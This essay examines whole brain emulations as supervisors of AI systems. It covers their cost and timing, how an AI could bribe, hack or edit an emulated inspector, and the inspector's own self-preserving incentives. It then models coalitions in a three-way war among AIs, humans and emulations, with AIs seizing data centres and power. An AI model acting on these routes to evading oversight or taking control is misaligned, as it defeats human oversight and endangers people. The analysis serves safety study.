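Biological humans could judge an emulation partly by the record of the person it was copied from. A judge with 30 years of published rulings, for example, has shown how she treats people who can't do her any favours, and no newly trained AI has a history like that. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon adds that people could confine a well-tested emulation to a very narrow role. But the judge built her record while other courts could overrule her, so it is weaker evidence of how she would use power that nobody could check.

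*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that an emulation might need to be more accurate to inherit someone's values than to do useful work. The first emulations able to inspect AIs might therefore not yet be trustworthy.

Emulations might have predictable limits because people have a huge amount of experience with human minds. 80,000 Hours thinks this experience might make emulations easier to understand than other AIs, and unintended behaviour easier to prevent. In the discussion of davidad's plan, one participant says that when human minds go wrong, they usually do so in recognisably human ways. But an emulation might be only "humanish", behaving like a person while working differently inside. Engineers can also build limits into an AI deliberately, and an emulation becomes less predictable once somebody modifies it.

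Voters might accept a ruling from an emulation of a former judge more readily than one from an AI. They would also find it easier to imagine what could go wrong, because people are familiar with ruthless humans abusing power. But a panel of biological judges with AI assistants would probably have at least as much public support and cost far less. The best reasons to use emulations are therefore that they would be copies of known people and would have human motives, both of which depend on the copying being accurate.

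### How much time would emulations gain?

Salamon argues mainly that emulations could give researchers more time to design safety measures. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a country with a similar lead developed emulations first and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, its emulated researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before anyone caught up. At five times human speed they would have 20 years, still enough for a great deal of research.

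The lead helps only if the emulations use it for safety work. Salamon points out that if biological researchers can design advanced AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Suppose one company runs ten emulated safety researchers and a rival runs ten emulated AI developers, all at five times human speed. Neither side gains on the other, but everyone else has a fifth as long to react. An institution that controlled who could run emulations and what the emulations worked on would therefore matter more than their speed.

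Supporters also expect that a society with many emulations would have to police its data centres to find stolen or enslaved copies, and that the same police could look for dangerous AIs. They also argue that employers who could hire emulations would have less reason to pay for more advanced AI. Both benefits require emulations to be common before advanced AI exists. Even then, a large population of emulations might make the economy grow so fast that spending on AI rose anyway.

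Some supporters would emulate a large group, perhaps 1,000 engineers, psychologists and philosophers, so that the honest majority could restrain anyone who proved dangerous. This works well if supervisors become corrupt independently of one another. If each of nine supervisors has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority is only about 0.09%. But all nine would rely on the same model of how synapses learn. If there were a 2% chance that an error in that model made every emulation callous, adding supervisors could not reduce the risk below 2%.

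### Late, expensive and hard to test

The first emulations would probably arrive after biological humans most needed their help, and AIs would have done most of the work of creating them. An AI that wanted a lenient supervisor could try to produce one while tracing the neurons or writing the simulation, and biological humans would have to catch it without help from emulations.

Even if price were no obstacle, there would be too few emulations to watch many AIs. Suppose 1% of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 ran 20 emulations and the rest ran AIs. At 8 to 16 chips per instance, there would be about 2.5 to 5 million AI instances, or at least 120,000 for each emulation. An emulation that worked nonstop at five times human speed could give each instance about a seventh of a second of thought per hour. It would need other AIs to choose which cases it reviewed, and biological inspectors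 could use the same AIs at much lower cost.

An emulation needs to be more accurate to supervise AIs than to do most other jobs. Davidad has said that an early emulation might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Such an emulation could judge a single document but wouldn't remember that the same AI had given a different account the day before. It might be worse if faulty learning rules slowly distorted the emulation's judgment, because people would go on trusting its rulings.

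There is also a dispute about whether people understand emulations or AIs better. AI developers can examine an AI's internal workings, and they will have put far more effort into designing, training and testing AIs than anyone has put into emulations. 80,000 Hours stresses people's long experience with one another. That experience helps people guess what somebody wants, but good liars still regularly fool them. An emulation is software too, so researchers could record everything its neurons did, but nobody has practice at inferring motives from such a record. People will probably understand AIs better than the first emulations, because a developer can run thousands of trials on an AI for less than the $8,000 that one subjective hour of an emulation would cost.

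Some of these objections would lose their force if emulations became cheap or governments halted AI development.

| Objection | If emulations become cheap | If AI development halts |
|---|---|---|
| They arrive too late | Still holds | Fails if the halt lasts long enough |
| They cost too much | Fails | Weaker, since a small research team might be enough |
| They may not think like the original | Stronger, if compression made them cheap | Weaker, since there is more time for testing |
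| Developers understand AIs better | Weaker, since tests cost less | Weaker, since emulation research can catch up |

The proposal is therefore more promising under a halt, though emulations would have fewer new AIs to supervise and would mostly do alignment research or help enforce the halt. Biological researchers could do that work too. Fifty emulations running at five times human speed would do 250 subjective years of thinking per calendar year, the same as 250 biological people. The emulations would be worth the expense only if the people copied were exceptionally good at the work.

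A cheaper plan would be to study one or two emulations as working examples of human values and use what researchers learn to train AIs. Timing is still a problem, and one person's values might not represent anyone else's. Researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned a lot about human values from human writing.

### Who would police the supervisors?

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that emulation can't solve the problem of aligning AI, because only an aligned AI could make emulation safe. He imagines emulations racing to improve themselves, where someone who raised their IQ to 1,000 would still be helpless if a person with Stalin's morals had reached 10,000. Most emulations would be among the losers, since a dictator could use torture and mind control more effectively in a virtual world than in a physical one. Dearnaley wants AIs to police the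 emulations instead, and thinks these AIs would have to be at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulation.

Supporters of emulated supervisors assume that a decent person would stay decent with authority over AIs, and they doubt that engineers can make an AI reliably selfless. Dearnaley instead expects power to corrupt even good people, and thinks an AI with no selfish desires is possible but very hard to build.

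If engineers could build Dearnaley's AI, biological humans could use it to supervise other AIs directly, and emulations would add little. Without it, nobody could police emulations that had become much cleverer than people. Emulated supervisors therefore make most sense while AIs are untrustworthy and the emulations remain at roughly human ability, so that biological humans can still supervise them.

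That balance would be hard to maintain. As AIs improved, the emulations supervising them would understand less of what they were inspecting, and could reasonably ask for upgrades. Each upgrade would make them better at the job but harder for biological humans to check. Refusing all upgrades would keep the emulations under control, but they would eventually fall too far behind the AIs to supervise them.

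Emulations would be less dangerous supervisors if they could only block an AI's actions, not give it orders. Fixed terms would also give biological humans regular chances to replace a supervisor who had changed. Shulman suggests that if emulations were cheap, a government could assign a loyal copy to watch each of the other residents. Whoever chose which saved version to copy would have more power than any police chief in history, so biological humans would need to split that decision among several institutions.

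### A supervisor who needs the same chips

Suppose the emulated lawyer inspects the AIs in her own data centre, and she suspects that one of them is planning to take control of the building. If she reports it, the managers may cut the power to everything, including her. Let p be the chance that the AI really is dangerous, B the value she puts on preventing the harm, s the chance that her report shuts down her own hardware, and C what she would lose if it did. Self-interest and concern for others together favour reporting when

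p × B > s × C.

A biological inspector could walk out of the building, so this kind of loss wouldn't affect her decision. The managers can reduce s for the lawyer by running her in a separate data centre with its own power supply. They can reduce C by keeping a backup and promising to restart her. If she believed the promise, a shutdown would then be more like a long sleep than a death.

She also has a reason to exaggerate the risks. If she certified that every AI was safe, her employer would no longer need her and could rent her 20,000 chips to AIs. Biological inspectors sometimes worry about losing their jobs too, but they don't depend on their employers for the hardware they think with. An institution could guarantee her hardware for a fixed number of years whatever she reported, much as some countries protect judges from dismissal.

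Someone other than the AI company would have to guarantee funding for the emulation that inspects its AIs. Very few emulations could pay for their own hardware, so a company that funded its supervisors could replace a strict one with a lenient one by not renewing the strict one's funding. A government would be a better funder, unless it was racing to build AI itself.

AIs could also offer an emulated inspector things that would mean little to a biological one, such as chips to run on permanently after her term ended. A biological inspector might take a bribe in money, but she wouldn't need the AIs' chips to stay alive.

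Finally, an AI might not need to bribe an emulated supervisor if it could break into her computer and edit her. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that developing emulation openly would make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but that openness might be more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness. A supervisor's reliability also depends on whether her computer can be secured. An AI capable enough to need supervision might also be good at finding security flaws, and the supervisor might not notice that she had been edited.

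### Bostrom's second transition

Even if emulations came first and supervised AIs well, more efficient AIs would probably follow, because they could do the same work on much less hardware. Bostrom calls this a second transition. *Superintelligence 27* gives several of his reasons why it would be safer than going straight to AI. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so new AIs would pull ahead less abruptly. The AIs would also be closer in ability to their supervisors. The group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing to beat rivals.

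But humanity would have to survive both transitions. Let r be the risk of catastrophe in going straight to AI, e the risk in the move to emulations, and a the risk in the later move from emulations to AI. Emulations make the future safer only if

(1 − e)(1 − a) > 1 − r.

If r is 30% and e is 10%, both invented figures, a must be below about 22%, which seems achievable if emulations help at all. If r is only 12%, with the same e, a must be below about 2%, so emulations would have to remove most of the risk from AI. Bostrom therefore thinks the case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who doubt that biological humans can learn to control AI. 80,000 Hours adds that research on emulation must also make emulation substantially more likely to arrive before other advanced AI, which now looks very difficult.

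If AIs of general human ability arrive before emulations, as seems likely, emulations could help only with the later move to much more capable AIs. Bostrom's reasons for optimism would then be weaker, since a few dozen emulations running at five times human speed would be few and slow compared with the AIs already running.

The supervisors might also disagree with biological humans about how long to delay advanced AI. Salamon suggests that emulations might take fewer risks because they could live indefinitely. An emulation with secure hardware could wait a century for advanced AI, but a biological human with cancer might want the most capable AI as soon as possible, in case it could find a cure.

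## Whom would emulations join in a three-way conflict?

If neither voters nor courts could settle a disagreement about how quickly to build better AI, and biological humans and AIs came into open conflict, emulations would have to pick a side, fight both or stay out. Sociologists have studied this kind of choice for over a century and found that the weakest of three parties can sometimes decide who wins.

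### Simmel's roles for a third party

In an essay published in 1902, *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that a third member changes a group much more than a fourth or fifth does. He also described several things the third member can do.

Emulations could mediate between humans and AIs. A go-between passes on each side's demands without the anger. Simmel thought this worked best if the mediator had no stake in the quarrel, and medieval Italian cities often hired judges from elsewhere for that reason. Mediating is harder for someone close to both sides, such as an emulation with a biological family and AI colleagues, because each side suspects favouritism.

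The third party can also profit from the quarrel. Simmel calls this role *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices". A small party in parliament can demand a great deal when the two large parties are nearly equal, since it needs only enough votes to tip the balance. Let AIs have strength a, biological humans h and emulations e, and suppose the stronger side always wins. Emulations then decide a fight between the other two whenever

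e > |a − h|.

The advantage disappears as soon as the other two make peace.

Finally, the third party can divide the others, backing one until the other is defeated and then attacking its former ally. Simmel gives a subtler example from Peru, where the Incas split a conquered people into two halves and gave each half a chief, one ranking slightly above the other. Chiefs of equal rank might have cooperated, and a chief who clearly outranked the other could have led both halves, but the slight difference in rank kept them jealous of each other. AIs could try something similar by treating emulations slightly better than biological humans, such as by giving them first claim on electricity in a shortage.

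### Caplow's theory and a board game

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory that predicted which two of three parties would ally. He assumed that stronger parties try to control weaker ones, and that each party would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none. He also assumed that allies combine their strength, and that a party that tries to force a weaker one into a bad alliance will drive it to ally with the third.

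Suppose the three parties have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, so that any two can beat the third. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, formalized Caplow's reasoning by counting how many others each member controls. In a winning pair, the stronger partner controls both its ally and the outsider, while the weaker partner controls only the outsider. The stronger partner therefore has two-thirds of the control and the weaker one-third.

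The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the theory in 1957 with 30 groups of three men. *Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation* (Preston, 1964) describes the game. Each player drew a counter marked with a strength and raced it along a path of 67 spaces. On each throw of a die, every player moved by the number rolled times his own strength, so the strongest was bound to win unless the other two joined forces. Two players could merge their counters at any time and move by their combined strength if they agreed how to split the 100-point prize.

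Each group played three games with each of six sets of strengths, for a total of 90 games per set. The last column shows Shelly's results for strengths of 4, 3 and 2, from *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions*.

| Alliance | Control for player 4 | Control for player 3 | Control for player 2 | Games out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
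| 4 and 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 20 |
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 59 |
| None | – | – | – | 2 |

The weakest player was in the winning pair in 79 games and the strongest in 29. Caplow had expected the weakest to join either of the others, since it would get a third of the control either way, but he hadn't predicted which alliance would be more common. Shelly describes a later revision by the psychologist Jerome Chertkoff that does predict this. The middle player gains more from allying with the weakest than with the strongest, so Chertkoff assumed it would always approach the weakest, while the other two would choose at random. An alliance forms when two players approach each other, which has a probability of 1 × ½ = ½ for the two weaker players and ½ × ½ = ¼ for the strongest and the weakest. That predicts a ratio of two to one, while the actual ratio was about three to one.

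Two other psychologists, Kelley and Arrowood, objected that the strengths on the counters meant very little. Any two players could win by pairing up, so the player with a 2 was as powerful as the player with a 4. In their version, people played 20 games with the same strengths, and in later games they came closer to treating all three players as equals. When Vinacke's group explained the point to players in advance, most still paired up as before, but those who understood it best did not, and AIs would presumably understand it immediately.

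The results also depended on who was playing. Vinacke and Gullickson (1963), in *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions*, studied games in which all three players had equal strength. Half of the groups of female students agreed to a three-way tie at least once in three games, compared with 7% of the groups of male students and 70% of the groups of boys aged seven and eight. Players who care about getting along may not gang up on anyone.

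States have more to lose than the participants in these experiments did, but they seem to behave similarly. Motin (2024) argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that when there are three great powers, the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. He also argues that such systems are more warlike than those with two great powers or with many.

### Two examples with emulations

Suppose AIs have a strength of 4, biological humans 3 and emulations 2. These numbers are invented, and 2 greatly overstates the strength of the first few dozen emulations. AIs would beat biological humans by 4 to 3 if emulations stayed out, but would lose by 5 to 4 if emulations joined the humans. Emulations are therefore pivotal, meaning that their choice of ally decides who wins, even though they are the weakest of the three.

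The other two parties are also pivotal, according to a measure devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The measure is how often each party turns a losing alliance into a winning one when the parties join one at a time, counted over every possible order. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, each party does this in two of the six orders. Emulations therefore have as much bargaining power as AIs but no more, and they could face an alliance of the other two.

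If the strength of AIs rises to 6, they can beat biological humans and emulations together by 6 to 5. In all six orders of joining, the alliance then becomes a winning one only when AIs join. Emulations have no leverage because AIs don't need their help and biological humans can't win with it. Vinacke and Arkoff's players faced a similar imbalance when the strengths were 4, 2 and 1. They formed no alliance in 60 of those 90 games, and in another 22 the strongest player agreed to share a prize he could have won alone. Shelly suggests that the men had got used to forming alliances in the other versions of the game. Emulations shouldn't expect AIs to make the same mistake.

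AIs might move quickly from a strength of 4 to a dominant position. If their strength doubled every year while the others stayed the same, they would overtake the other two combined in about four months. If emulations' strength also doubled every year, it would take seven months, so emulations that wanted to bargain would have to do it early in either case.

In a real conflict, the stronger side doesn't always win. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the fight, and that AIs have a strength of 6, biological humans 3 and emulations 2. AIs would then have a 73% chance of beating biological humans with emulations' help, 67% if emulations stayed out and 55% if emulations fought against them. Emulations' support would still be useful to either side, though AIs would be the favourites in every case.

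### Why the weaker partner should worry

Vinacke and Arkoff's players couldn't break an alliance once they had formed it, but allies in a war could. If they had just defeated the only party able to hold them to their promises, the stronger ally might have little reason to keep its promises.

In the earlier example, AIs have a strength of 4, biological humans 3 and emulations 2. If promises are worthless and any two victors will then fight each other, the weaker partner in any alliance would be the next victim. Emulations that helped biological humans destroy the AIs would then face a stronger opponent, and so would emulations that helped AIs destroy biological humans. Biological humans would have the same problem if they joined AIs against emulations. The weaker partner should therefore refuse to join, in which case nobody attacks and all three survive. With strengths of 6, 3 and 2, this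 protection is gone because AIs need no partner.

Biological humans would need emulations as long as AIs remained a threat, so emulations would have a reason to help resist the AIs but not to help destroy them. Biological humans might see this restraint as disloyalty, especially if emulations argued for a ceasefire just as the war was going well.

Biological humans could make a better, credible offer by handing over some of their strength before the fight. If they gave emulations half a unit, each group would have 2.5. Together they would still beat the AIs by 5 to 4, and afterwards neither could easily overpower the other. AIs would have to give up a whole unit to offer the same security, which would leave them and the emulations with 3 each. In practice, biological humans might transfer ownership and physical control of a data centre and the power station that supplies it.

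Victory over the AIs could upset this balance, because captured chips could run more emulations but couldn't produce more biological humans. Emulations might soon become the stronger partner, and biological humans who foresaw this might insist on destroying the chips. AIs would have less to fear from an alliance with emulations, because they could use captured chips too.

Preston had 40 groups of three each play 30 games in which players could abandon their partners. Players broke alliances in many games, though they usually found reasons to keep them. Those who allied with the weaker of their two opponents won more points than those who chose the stronger. Even so, most players began by choosing the stronger, and those whom Preston had urged to compete kept choosing the stronger. Emulations that saw an alliance as temporary might similarly prefer the AIs, even if biological humans were the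 better choice.

Distrust can also make an alliance fight harder. Niou and Zeigler model enemies who unite against a common threat while fearing each other. The allies commit more resources early and rely less on each other's efforts, which makes them more likely to win. But the weaker ally has to commit a larger share of its resources, which for emulations would include the chips they run on.

### Who controls the electricity?

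Caplow's theory adds allies' strengths together and assumes that nobody can take those strengths away. But an emulation has strength only while its computer is running. If AIs controlled the data centres, they could switch off any emulations that sided with biological humans. The emulations' strength would then fall from 2 to 0, and AIs would beat humans by 4 to 3.

If biological humans controlled the power stations, they could threaten both AIs and emulations. They might win without the emulations' help, but a general blackout would also stop any emulations on their side. To keep those allies running, they would need to power at least one friendly data centre, and AIs would have strong reason to break into it. Control of chip plants would take longer to matter because existing chips last for several years. A side that held only the plants could lose the war before new chips made much difference.

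Whoever can switch emulations off can limit what they do, whichever side the emulations would prefer to help. A few sites with their own generators and guards would give emulations more independence than a larger number of chips in someone else's building.

### Could emulations stay neutral?

Consider a case where the three parties have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and AIs are the strongest. If emulations stayed neutral, the AIs would defeat biological humans. Emulations would then face the AIs alone and would lose unless the war had badly weakened the AIs.

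If each unit of strength destroys one enemy unit, AIs would finish a war against humans with a strength of 1, and neutral emulations, with a strength of 2, would be the strongest party left. But the stronger side in a war often loses less than it destroys. If the AIs lost fewer than two units, they would still be stronger than the emulations, which would have let their only possible ally be destroyed.

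Emulations could stay neutral only if both sides left them alone. Simmel observed that in periods of upheaval, people treat anyone who isn't with them as an enemy. Emulations would be unusually easy to draw into the conflict, because both sides might want their chips and electricity. Neutrality looks more realistic in a long political dispute, where emulations could trade their support one issue at a time, or when biological humans and AIs are so evenly matched that neither can spare the strength to attack a third party.

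### Are AIs a natural coalition?

The analysis so far treats each party as a single bloc. In an essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's complaint that people who fear AI treat AIs as a hostile "other". A reader replied that the essay had missed another of Hanson's points. Clever people could probably defeat everybody else if they united, but they don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group and want many different things. The reader argued that AIs needn't form a natural coalition either, and that each side in a future conflict could include both humans and AIs.

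Suppose AIs split into two rival blocs with a strength of 2 each, while biological humans still have 3 and emulations 2. Biological humans can now win with any one ally. If every party takes a side, the other three can beat them only by uniting. The four parties can join an alliance in 24 different orders. Biological humans are the party whose arrival makes the alliance strong enough to win in 12 of those orders, compared with four for each of the others. By this measure, biological humans' share of the bargaining power rises from a third to a half. The emulations' share falls from a third to a sixth, because biological humans could recruit either AI bloc instead. Biological humans therefore have much more to gain than emulations from keeping AIs divided.

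The comparison with clever people has weaknesses. Clever people have parents, children and friends of ordinary ability, and they depend on others for food and shelter. They also can't inspect each other's minds, whereas AIs might read each other's code and make agreements that neither biological humans nor emulations could check. Many AIs might also be copies of one model, with the same goals.

AIs could act together without forming a lasting alliance. Rival AIs could agree to divide up what biological humans owned, then go back to competing. Another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that, unless many AIs are robustly aligned, outcomes for humans may be much the same with or without a unified AI coalition. For example, two AI blocs at war might both seize farmland for data centres. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social pressure will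 restrain AIs once they have most of the hard power.

Being able to form a coalition doesn't mean AIs would form one, but they may have other reasons to unite, and those reasons would probably become stronger with time. As long as rival companies and governments can switch off and retrain their AIs, those AIs may well end up on opposite sides. Once AIs control their own hardware and can check each other's promises, biological humans and emulations would be unwise to rely on the AIs staying divided.

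### Four possible line-ups

| Line-up | Balance of strength | Control of hardware | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations with biological humans | AIs are strongest, but the other two can beat them together | Biological humans or emulations control the emulations' power supply | Biological humans have already handed over property or legal rights |
| Emulations with AIs | AIs need help to win, or are so strong that resistance is hopeless | AIs run the emulations' data centres | Biological humans have threatened to delete or enslave emulations |
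| Emulations ruling alone | Emulations outmatch the other two combined | Emulations own chip plants and power stations | Emulations trust each other more than any outsider |
| Mixed coalitions | No party is united | Different companies and countries run different emulations | Partners have worked together for years |

For strengths of 4, 3 and 2, Vinacke and Arkoff's results would suggest an alliance between emulations and biological humans, though Caplow's theory would equally allow one with AIs. Family ties and shared law could reinforce an alliance with biological humans. It would be hardest to keep together near the end of a successful war, when emulations would start to worry about what biological humans planned to do next.

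Emulations might join AIs for two reasons. If AIs needed their help, emulations could ask for chips and protection in advance. If AIs were already dominant, emulations could only hope that surrendering early would earn them better treatment. AIs might keep a promise of better treatment because it required few resources, but emulations would have no way to enforce it.

For emulations to rule alone, they would have to be stronger than AIs and biological humans combined. If the others stayed at 4 and 3, emulations would have to grow from 2 to more than 7. In Hanson's forecast, where the economy doubles every month, that could take less than two months. At the hardware requirement estimated in the 2026 memo, however, all of that year's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations. Ruling alone would therefore require emulations that need much less hardware, and probably a long halt in AI development.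 Even then, rival emulation clans might fight each other.

Mixed coalitions seem the most likely at first, because the earliest emulations would depend on different patrons. An emulation owned by an American company and one owned by the Chinese government might be on opposite sides, each working with biological humans and AIs. These coalitions could last as long as the AIs on each side distrusted those on the other. If the AIs made a separate peace with each other, the emulations and biological humans on the two sides would have to decide quickly whether they could become allies.
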